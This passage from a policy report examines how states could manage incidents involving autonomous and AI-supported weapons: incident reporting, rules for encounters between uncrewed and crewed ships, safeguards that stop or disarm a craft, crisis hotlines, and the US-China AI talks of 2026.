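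This works because the agency that receives the reports cannot punish anyone and people who report get something in return. A military could create both conditions by giving the task to an office outside the chain of command. The system also depends on readers who fly similar aircraft and, like the reporter, want to avoid a crash. That is true within one military and among allies that operate the same weapon, but a rival might want to learn about a fault to exploit it.

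Reports would be hard to keep anonymous even within a single country. NASA receives so many aviation safety reports that it is hard to tell which pilot filed one. But if a navy has only one squadron of autonomous boats and one of them fires on a trawler, everyone will know who reported it.

### Early notification of nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told the outside world nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

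The convention applies when an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The government concerned must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, of the nature, time and exact location of the accident. It must then pass on what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. Each party names a contact point, and the agency's own must be reachable at all hours.

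Governments have little to gain from hiding an accident that instruments abroad will detect anyway. The same is true when an autonomous weapon hits a foreign ship, since the ship's government will soon know about the attack. But other governments will not learn of most near misses unless someone reports them.

The convention also has an easier task than an agreement on weapons would have. After a reactor accident, neighbouring countries need to know where the cloud is going so that they can protect people. They can do this without knowing which valve failed, and nobody mistakes the fallout for an attack. When a weapon hits a ship, the ship's government already knows the time and place, and it most needs to know whether somebody ordered the attack. The convention does not require states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but they may do so voluntarily, and the five recognized nuclear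 powers declared that they would.

Argüello nevertheless recommends that military AI adapt practices from the nuclear field rather than copy them mechanically, and argues that a crisis is the worst time to build a communication channel. The convention is a good model for contact points and a short first message. The aviation system is a better model for learning from faults inside a military. Neither offers much help with explaining an accident to a suspicious rival.

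### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can carry out much of an engagement against aircraft or incoming missiles automatically. Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both men aboard. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and hit it without hurting anyone.

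In May 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The table fits the inquiry's main findings into a model incident report. The last column is a judgement about who would receive each item in the first week if the country operating the weapon could choose.

| Field | What the inquiry found | Who would be told in the first week |
|---|---|---|
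| Time, place and weapon | 23 March 2003, on the approach to an air base in Kuwait; Patriot battery | The public |
| Harm | One Tornado destroyed, two British airmen killed | The public |
| What the system took the target for | A missile that homes in on radars, because of the aircraft's flight path | The ally |
| Settings behind that classification | Very broad, to cover missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq had | Nobody |
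| Identification signals | No reply from the Tornado, probably because its equipment had failed; the battery also lacked one set of codes | The ally, but without the codes |
| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery | Nobody |
| Human decision | The crew fired in self-defence after training that had paid little attention to false alarms | Nobody until the inquiry ended |

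An Iraqi commander could have used information about which flight paths made a Patriot fire, or the fact that a battery near the border had poor communications. A government at war therefore has a real reason to withhold these details. But other Patriot crews needed the same information immediately, and could get it only through internal military reports. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, the system also misclassified the Navy jet as an incoming missile.

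The published summary shows how much a government can disclose once the urgency has passed. It described the classification settings as too broad but did not give their values. The summary appeared 14 months after the shootdown. A report published that late can improve the next version of a weapon, but it cannot calm a crisis.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published its own summary in January 2005. It criticized the system's heavy reliance on automatic operation and the training that had taught crews to trust the software. It also found that the electronic identification of friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. The military had found the problem in training, without any deaths, and still had not fixed it. More reports would not have helped much unless someone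 had been obliged to act on them.

The British also had advantages that a rival would lack. They had no reason to suspect that the Americans had fired on purpose, and they had their own investigators near the scene.

### Disclosure after a strike in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and its building had once belonged to the base.

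In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible and traced the mistake to outdated target data. At about the same time, the head of US Central Command said his forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data, and that humans always made the final decision about what to strike. News organizations had already reported that American planners were using Maven, a decision-support system that can suggest and rank targets. Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary asking whether AI had helped select the school.

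About two weeks after the strike, unnamed officials had given a probable cause and a named official had made a general statement about AI, but the public had no official account of whether the two were connected. Outdated data can mislead a human planner even when no AI is involved. A decision-support system could have made the error more likely by passing the old entry along faster than officers could check it, or it could have had nothing to do with the school. To find out, an investigator would need to know whether the system had recommended the building, how old its information was, and how long the approving officer had spent looking at the target.

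The weapon used at Minab was not autonomous, so a rule limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike. An incident agreement would have to include decision-support systems to cover such cases.

### Secrecy and legal liability

Militaries object that a useful report will reveal how a weapon works. Türkiye said on 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, that nothing in the Geneva report should be read as requiring states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. That limit is reasonable and still lets states report a great deal. The first message to another government needs none of this information, and the British summary of 2004 explained a fault without revealing the settings behind it.

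The objection is stronger when the fault is what needs to stay secret. If a navy admits that fishing vessels sailing close together confuse its boats, a rival can send fishing vessels in close formation. A government could still say that the attack was unintended and that it has withdrawn the boats, then describe the cause after it has repaired them.

Lawyers worry that reporting a weapon malfunction could create evidence for a claim for damages or a criminal case against a commander. States have settled claims for damages without accepting legal liability. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families on those terms. An incident agreement could likewise provide that a notification does not count as an admission.

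A reporting system that protected everyone who used it could shield people who had committed war crimes. The aviation system avoids this by excluding crimes from its protection, and a military version could do the same. Operators would then have good reason to keep quiet about the most serious incidents, so investigators would need logs and recordings of them.

### Propaganda and disbelief

When a government reports an accident, its opponents can quote the report as proof that using the weapons is reckless, and leave out that the other side reports nothing. This is a good argument against publishing near misses that nobody else has seen, and a reason to let states exchange some reports in confidence, as the nuclear convention permits. The argument is weaker once people have died, because the other side will then have wreckage, witnesses and pictures, and a government that stays silent leaves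 its opponents to explain them.

The most serious objection is that a rival may not believe the report. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States apologized, paid compensation and sent a senior diplomat to Beijing to explain that its planners had used faulty maps and databases, but the Chinese government rejected the explanation.

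A more encouraging case began on 9 March 2022, when an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan announced the intrusion the next day. India did not acknowledge the launch until 11 March, and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately and asked for a joint investigation, which did not take place. In August India dismissed three air force officers because an inquiry found that they had not followed procedure, so its first explanation had been incomplete at best.

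Pakistan did not retaliate. India's statement may have helped, but the missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, so the incident is weak evidence that a late and incomplete report would prevent retaliation after a deadly accident. An earlier message would at least have spared Pakistani officers two days of guessing.

Argüello calls for mechanisms to distinguish accidents, malfunctions and deliberate acts, but does not describe one. The most convincing evidence would probably be actions that would disadvantage a deliberate attacker. A government could withdraw every weapon of the same type, which would weaken it in the middle of a crisis. A rival that still doubted the explanation could watch whether the weapons stayed in port. The government could also hand over records it could not have altered, or point to a flaw it had disclosed before the accident, as Shoker and colleagues suggested.

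## Rules for encounters between uncrewed and crewed forces

Rules for encounters apply before anything has gone wrong. They limit how close captains and pilots may come to a foreign ship, specify which signals to use and ban certain actions, so that rivals do not mistake ordinary contact for the start of an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such rules in 1972, and most proposals for uncrewed craft adapt them.

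### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

By 1968, American and Soviet forces had been having dangerous encounters at sea for nearly a decade. Aircraft made low passes, forces staged mock attacks, and ships bumped each other on purpose. On 25 May that year, a Soviet bomber made several close passes over the American carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew (Pedrozo, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, 2012). The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

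Captains had to follow the ordinary traffic rules of the sea and stay far enough from the other side's ships to avoid any risk of collision. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at those ships, and they could not launch objects towards them or light up their bridges. They had to keep clear of ships that were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship could spy on another but not get in its way. Pilots could not fly mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships.

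Most of the signals came from codes that seafarers already used. Captains signalled before launching aircraft and when submarines were exercising nearby. According to Raynova's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (2016), each side also had to broadcast warnings of dangerous activities three to five days ahead. After a collision or other incident, the navies exchanged information through their naval attachés in Washington and Moscow, without involving diplomats. Delegations of officers met once a year to review the incidents.

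The annual meetings gave each navy a chance to change the other's habits. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) also describes how the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the US Navy complained of eight incidents involving the *Harlan County*, a landing ship it had sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and its leaders considered postponing the May meeting in protest. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress for violations, and the delegation went to Moscow but skipped the lavish outings.

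The Soviets wanted the Incidents at Sea agreement to set fixed minimum distances. The US Navy refused and still opposed the idea in 2017, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. Captains therefore have to judge for themselves when a close pass becomes a threat. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the American destroyer *Porter* at more than 500 knots, fast enough to cover that distance in about 0.7 seconds.

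Autonomous craft strengthen the case for fixed distances. A captain can interpret "remain well clear", but a programmer usually has to turn it into a specific distance. Foreign captains won't know that distance unless governments agree on one or publish their own.

### What is known of its effect

Pedrozo reports that incidents of all kinds, not just collisions, fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Relations between the two governments were improving anyway, so the agreement probably does not explain the whole drop. The Yom Kippur War of October 1973 is better evidence because relations were tense. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and the two navies had no serious incident.

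The agreement did not end deliberate bumping. In February 1988 Soviet warships struck two American ships in the Black Sea. CNAS counts this as a violation, but the Americans were sailing through waters that the Soviet Union regarded as its own, and the agreement covered only the high seas. The governments disagreed about whether the ships had a right to be there, and no rule about safe distances could settle that. They later negotiated a separate text on that question.

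Russian pilots flew several more close passes in 2016 and 2017. In one, a fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft. Delegations from both navies still met in Moscow in July 2018 for the yearly review, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018).

### The Pacific agreements

On 22 April 2014, 21 states approved the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea at a naval symposium in Qingdao, China. The code asks warships and naval aircraft to keep a safe speed and distance and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radars, according to *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* by the Chinese officer Zhou (2014).

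The American and Chinese defence ministries signed their own memorandum that November and added an annex on aircraft in 2015. The annex applies "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", which leaves pilots wide discretion, as The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) shows. It asks aircrews to refrain from uncivil language. Chinese warships have since passed dangerously close to American ones, including in the South China Sea in 2018 and the Taiwan Strait in 2023.

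Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, argued in 2012 that copying the 1972 agreement would not work with China. The Soviets, like the Americans, wanted free access to the world's oceans, whereas China objects to American military surveys and surveillance off its coast. Much of the harassment of US ships also came from vessels outside the Chinese navy. In March 2009 two cargo ships, acting with three Chinese government vessels, tried to snag the sonar cable of the US surveillance ship *Impeccable* and then stopped in front of it. An agreement between the two navies would not have covered the cargo ships.

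Uncrewed boats widen this gap because private companies now operate them in disputed waters. The Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war privatised* reports that drones made by the company Seasats have photographed Chinese vessels near Guam, Taiwan and the Philippines. The company uses these encounters to pitch investors, so it has a reason to seek more of them.

Even a navy's uncrewed boats may fall outside the Pacific rules. The 2014 memorandum uses the law of the sea's definition of a warship, which requires a crew under military discipline. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, concludes that both the memorandum and the Qingdao code appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum has a rule against shining lights at a bridge or lasers at people, but no equivalent rule against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. It also forbids salvaging the other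 side's military vessels without consent, but in December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for five days.

### The 2021 and 2024 proposals

In a 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement". States would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other forces, share information about sending them into disputed areas, and resolve complaints between their militaries, possibly with a hotline. The agreement need not be legally binding. It would set rules for outward behaviour, which rivals can observe without seeing the systems' code.

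One model for these rules is prize law, which told warships and privateers which vessels they could attack and how to treat captured crews. Captains needed such rules because they spent months beyond the reach of their governments' orders, much like an autonomous boat that has lost its link. But in the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to follow prize law, so their commanders stopped following it. A rule that leaves autonomous craft defenceless in wartime would probably be abandoned too.

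In 2020 Zhou Bo, who had written about the Qingdao code, called for confidence-building measures between the United States and China that would include military AI. He also cited the 1972 agreement. His article shows some interest within the Chinese military, but it does not establish a government position.

Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine officer, developed the idea into specific provisions in CNAS's 2024 report. The United States and its allies would first declare that they would apply existing rules to their own uncrewed craft. Washington would then seek small amendments to its agreements with Beijing, and later a broader set of measures:

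- Standard signals and radio frequencies would let a crewed ship communicate with an uncrewed one, or with its operators, as far as this is feasible.
- Neither side would blind the sensors that uncrewed craft use to navigate and avoid collisions, or interfere with their control links.
- In some areas, uncrewed craft would operate only unarmed. Neither government is likely to accept permanent zones in waters it disputes, so one or both militaries would announce them during a crisis.
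- A military that lost control of a craft would tell the other side that it had "gone rogue".
- Uncrewed craft would not carry nuclear weapons.

The rule on control links has a precedent in a 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities. According to Raynova, a side that detected harmful interference with its command networks could inform the other side, which had to stop the interference if it found that it was responsible.

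Shugart would also let either side exempt its uncrewed craft from every measure except the nuclear one, at any time and for as long as necessary. This would make the package easier to sign, but a government could drop the rules just as a crisis began. If the government had to announce the exemption, foreign captains would at least know that they could no longer rely on the rules.

### The tabletop exercise

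CNAS tested a draft of these proposals in 2023 with the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. The participants included current and former American officials, military officers, diplomatic experts and staff from AI companies. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises around the disputed Spratly Islands. The United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both sides deployed large numbers of uncrewed ships and aircraft. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the organizers divided the participants into groups and asked each group to imagine how the crisis would unfold if different measures had been in place beforehand. Founders Pledge, a charity, helped pay for the project and sent the participant who wrote this account.

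Shugart reports that the measures might do little in a full-blown crisis, because governments may want to use drones for the very behaviour the rules forbid. Sinking an uncrewed boat shows resolve without killing anyone, which he calls a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. Lin-Greenberg's wargames support this view, since none of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. A rule that gave drones the same protection as crewed ships could therefore remove a relatively safe way for governments to confront each other.

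Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the participants still thought the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused or cheated. Shugart argued that the United States would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. Careful behaviour by one side also removes some of the confusion, even if the other side is reckless.

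The exercise was useful for looking for weaknesses in a draft. It is much weaker evidence of what Chinese and American commanders would do, because the participants spent a day imagining a crisis. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

### Stopping a craft

Operators recall an uncrewed craft by radio, so they cannot recall it if jamming has cut the link. Horowitz and Scharre warn that an autonomous craft could then keep fighting after its government has agreed to a ceasefire. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because news of a peace treaty had not reached them.

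Deactivation switches off a craft's weapons, though the craft itself may keep moving. If deactivation requires an order, jamming blocks that order too. Engineers can instead have the craft stay armed only while it receives a coded permission, say every ten minutes, so that jamming would disarm it. That would suit a tense peacetime patrol, but in a war it would let the enemy switch off the craft's weapons. Navies would therefore want a different setting for wartime, and a rival could not see which one was active.

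A self-neutralizing weapon makes itself harmless without an order, for instance by disabling its warhead or sinking. States accepted this principle for simpler weapons in a 1907 Hague convention, which required drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after those who laid them lost control of them. An internal timer can neutralize a weapon even under jamming. But if the weapon neutralizes itself when it loses contact with its operators, an enemy with a powerful jammer could disable a whole squadron of uncrewed boats and perhaps collect them.

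Limits on area keep a craft, or at least its attacks, inside a set boundary. Most craft find their position by satellite, and jamming those signals forces them to rely on motion sensors, which drift. If the error grows by one nautical mile an hour, a boat trying to hold its position ten miles inside the boundary could reach the line after ten hours without detecting it. The software can allow for this by moving the boundary inward by a mile each hour. False satellite signals are more dangerous than jamming, because the boat may calculate that it is well inside its area when it is actually outside.

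A limit on duration needs only an internal clock, so jamming does not affect it unless the clock takes its time from satellites. It also limits distance. A boat that travels at 20 knots and loses permission to attack after 12 hours cannot attack more than 240 nautical miles from where it started. But if the governments agree to a ceasefire one hour after launch, the weapon may remain dangerous for another 11 hours. A shorter limit reduces that risk but makes the craft less useful. A navy could preserve some of that usefulness by limiting the permission to attack instead of the voyage. The craft could then patrol for weeks without permission to attack, and its operators could renew the permission only when they needed to.

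On peacetime patrols, it is probably safest to give an uncrewed craft a short-lived permission that expires by its own clock and an order to turn away if its communications link fails.

### Rules against firing first

Horowitz and Scharre suggest a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous craft would fire only after being fired on. If every country adopted it and every system worked perfectly, no autonomous craft would start a fight. A government could also declare the policy on its own and warn that its craft would return fire, which might deter attacks.

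The rule depends on software recognizing an attack. A boat could mistake a flare or a warning shot for an attack and fire in response. A second boat with the same rule would then correctly detect an attack and fire too. Governments would also have to decide whether ramming, blinding lasers and jamming count as attacks. CNAS notes in its 2024 report that a rival may provoke a craft to learn how it responds.

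CNAS also argues that modern naval combat favours whichever side attacks effectively first, so commanders who expected a war would be under pressure to abandon the rule. This pressure is strongest for large warships, which are expensive and carry crews. An uncrewed patrol boat can wait with less at stake, and in peacetime its government could go further by forbidding it to fire without a human order. The government might lose some boats, but a software error could not turn a warning shot into a battle. This ban would not suit armed drones that protect a crewed ship from missiles, because sailors could die while the drones waited for an order.

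### Marking autonomous craft

A navy could mark its autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast so that foreign captains would recognize them as autonomous. Horowitz and Scharre point out that such a mark is useful only if states have good reason to use it honestly. Since outsiders can't check the software, a state might mark a piloted boat as autonomous so that rivals would fear an automatic response, or leave an autonomous boat unmarked to protect it.

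Accurately marking a craft as uncrewed could also invite attack. In the survey experiment described earlier, American respondents were far more willing to shoot down a foreign drone than a crewed aircraft. A captain who knows from the mark that nobody is aboard loses one of his main reasons for restraint. He may also realize that he can confuse the craft with tricks that would not fool a person.

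A mark that means "uncrewed" is more promising than one that gives a level of autonomy. Foreign officers can often confirm it by looking, and fishermen and merchant captains who see it will know that a hail may go unanswered. The mark would still make some attacks more likely, but those attacks would kill nobody. The greater danger is that a captain will wrongly believe a crewed vessel is empty, so the rules should forbid crewed vessels from carrying the mark.

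### Illustration: a patrol drone meets a destroyer

In an invented example, an armed, uncrewed patrol boat and a foreign destroyer are ten nautical miles apart at night and approaching each other at a combined 40 knots. The destroyer's captain will treat the boat as a threat if it comes within two nautical miles, which will happen in 12 minutes at their current speed.

| Time | Without rules | With rules |
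|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The captain hails the boat and gets no answer | The boat broadcasts that it is uncrewed, and the captain reaches its operators on the agreed frequency |
| 4 minutes | The destroyer jams the boat's link as a precaution | The destroyer leaves the link alone, and the boat changes course to stay at least three miles away |
| 8 minutes | The boat, cut off from its operators, keeps approaching to identify the ship | A fault cuts the link; the boat turns away, disarms itself and signals that its operators have lost control |
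| 12 minutes | The captain fires warning shots; the software treats them as an attack, and the boat returns fire and kills two sailors | The operators confirm the fault by radio, and the captain keeps his distance with his guns ready |

In the first version, jamming stops the operators from calling the boat back, so it responds automatically. The captain acted reasonably on what he knew, and the boat followed its program. In the second version, the boat's turn away matters more than its signal, because an attacker could send a false signal to get closer. The captain should believe the signal only if the boat's movements match it.

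The rules should also leave the captain free to fire if the boat keeps coming. If he fires, the disarmed boat will not fire back, and its government will lose a boat but no one will die. The navies could then discuss the fault at their next meeting, or sooner if it looked likely to happen again.

### Deliberate acts

On 14 March 2023 Russian fighters intercepted an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it before one struck its propeller, and the Americans had to bring the drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had entered airspace Russia had restricted for its war in Ukraine. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said the harassment was intentional but that he did not know whether the collision was.

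Shugart writes that the pilots' behaviour would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement defines aircraft as "manned", so an amendment could extend it to drones. An amendment probably would not have saved the drone, because Russian pilots had made similarly dangerous passes at crewed ships and aircraft, which the agreement did protect. But it would have given the Americans a clear violation to raise with the Russian navy.

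India and China agreed in 1996 that their troops would not open fire within two kilometres of their disputed border. On 15 June 2020, soldiers fought there by hand and with improvised weapons, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died. India's foreign minister said that his country's soldiers were carrying firearms but did not use them, in line with the agreements. The agreements did not prevent the fight, but the firearms rule seems to have kept it from becoming much deadlier. A zone where uncrewed craft must be unarmed could work similarly, since two boats that ram each other do less damage than two that exchange missiles. On some craft, a rival could also see that the weapons had been removed.

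In September 2020 soldiers fired shots on the India-China border for the first time in 45 years, and each government blamed the other. CNAS describes how breaking one rule can weaken adherence to the others, and reports that some Indians now regard the border agreements as nearly meaningless.

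## Crisis channels and the talks between the United States and China

When a weapon breaks the rules for encounters, by mistake or on orders, the governments involved need to talk quickly. A hotline is a link they set up in advance for this, with agreed contacts at each end. The United States and the Soviet Union opened one in 1963. The United States and China have had several since 1998, and in September 2026 they agreed to add one for AI incidents.

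### What a call can achieve

Suppose an American uncrewed boat fires on a Chinese coastguard ship. Within minutes, the boat's supervisors know that they didn't order it to fire, but they don't know why it did. Their regional commander orders that similar boats hold fire and asks Washington for permission to contact China. Officials then draft and translate a message. A Chinese duty officer has to find someone with the authority to order Chinese forces to wait, and that order has to reach every ship and drone in the area.

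A president can promise the most in a crisis call, but usually hears about the incident last and knows the least about it. Regional commanders can check the facts and stop their own weapons. Duty officers are the quickest to reach but can only pass messages on.

The caller can't prove in the first hour that the attack was a malfunction, so it is best to say things the listener can check. If the American commander says that all his boats are turning south and will stay 20 miles away, Chinese radar operators can confirm it within minutes. He can also say when he will call again, which gives the other side a reason to wait.

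### Illustration: how fast the weapons respond

An earlier illustration supposed that each engagement triggers 1.2 more on average. Keep that invented figure, and suppose that an hour passes between the first shot and the moment when forces on both sides have orders to stop. If the weapons answer each attack within two minutes, 30 rounds of responses fit into the hour, and the expected total is

1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2³⁰ ≈ 1,420 engagements.

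Both sides would run out of boats long before that. Shortening the hour to 20 minutes would still allow ten rounds and about 32 engagements. But if each response has to wait half an hour for an officer's approval, only two rounds fit into the full hour, for a total of about 3.6 engagements.

The officers in this example approve every response, which leaves time for a call that can end the fighting, though the delay alone would not end it. Once the two sides agree to stop, the order must also reach the weapons, so boats whose communications may be jammed still need a permission to attack that expires automatically.

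### The link between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. They chose teleprinters over telephones because written text leaves time for translation and is harder to misunderstand than speech. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour.

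On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israel attacked the American spy ship *Liberty*, which it said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. The message worked well because the Soviets could see the aircraft, and it gave them an innocent explanation before they had settled on a hostile one.

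Leaders could still deceive each other over the link. In December 1979, President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter said publicly that this was untrue.

The 1963 memorandum set up the link for emergencies but did not define them. In 1971 the two governments defined some, promising to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. In 1987 they agreed to open centres, staffed around the clock, that exchange routine notifications about missile launches and other military matters. This routine work gives the staff practice for a crisis. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the system to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference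 in the American election.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin, who did not speak to him for a week. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the American crew of 24 landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. In the first hours after the collision, Chinese officials did not take calls from the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher.

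The two defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia policy, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used such hotlines, no one had answered. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. The countries' defence ministers held no substantive talks until April 2024.

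Chinese officers have sometimes talked with their American counterparts at tense moments. In October 2020 General Milley called Li Zuocheng, his counterpart, because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, and told him that none was coming. Nobody knows whether the call prevented a crisis. The two staffs had time to arrange the call because neither side had fired a shot.

American officials tend to see a hotline as safety equipment that should work however bad relations are. Chinese officials more often see communication as following from trust, and may suspend it in protest. In August 2022, China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

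China also has a strategic reason for caution, because reliable channels would make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to its coast. Chinese officials have compared this to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. In June 2023 Defence Minister Li Shangfu said the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

Some of the silence may have a simpler cause. Chinese officers probably cannot say anything of substance until the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position, so they have little reason to answer the phone before then. If the leaders take half a day, weapons on both sides have to hold their fire for that long, which is difficult for systems built to respond in seconds.

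### Official talks on AI since 2023

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The delegations did not meet again under Biden, although he and Xi issued a statement on AI and nuclear weapons in November 2024.

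The talks resumed under Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026). The summit's main phrase was a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability means that no nuclear power has reason to strike first, but the two governments meant different things by the phrase. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts of the summit and found that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine.

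In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on AI policy and economic relations with China, said the greatest risk with AI was that China might get ahead. He added that China was willing to talk only because the United States was in the lead. By this reasoning, China could lose interest in the talks if it caught up.

Bessent pressed for an incident channel when he met Chinese officials on the weekend before Xi's state visit in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The meetings were economic and trade consultations (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). On 21 September, the agreement on the channel was still waiting for Trump's decision (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026, *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*). Both governments announced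 it after the visit ended on 25 September.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China.

### What the governments wrote and what officials said

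The September announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the technology "SI", short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. It said the two sides had agreed on this name, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

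Officials went further in their spoken remarks. The table lists these alongside the White House text from September and the Chinese accounts of the two meetings, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| Subject | In writing | Bessent's remarks |
|---|---|---|
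| Dialogue | Both governments, September: exchange views on risks and benefits | Share methods for testing advanced models before release |
| Incident channel | Both governments, September: establish one for AI (or SI) incidents | Alert each other directly to serious incidents |
| Human control | China, November: AI should always remain under human control | Humans should always take part in military decisions |
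| Military crisis communication | China, September: the armed forces will conclude a memorandum as soon as possible | Not part of his reported remarks on AI |

The human-control row shows the widest gap. Bessent described the agreement on military decisions in a television interview on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and in the same sentence that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement.

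The first rule would require a human to take part whenever a patrol boat returned fire. Under the last, an admiral's decision to send out a fleet of autonomous boats would be enough human involvement, and the boats could then choose their own targets. Even a wrongful attack that killed sailors might not break that rule, because one boat firing on one ship is hardly a major operation.

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks does not mention military decisions. Xi's remark about human control follows a call to guard against the security risks of AI, so it could equally refer to a model that escapes its developers' control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The evidence for a military agreement is therefore mostly the statement of a treasury secretary, who does not command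 the armed forces.

### The incident channel's scope

After the September summit, Berkowitz reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Neither government has reported using the channel.

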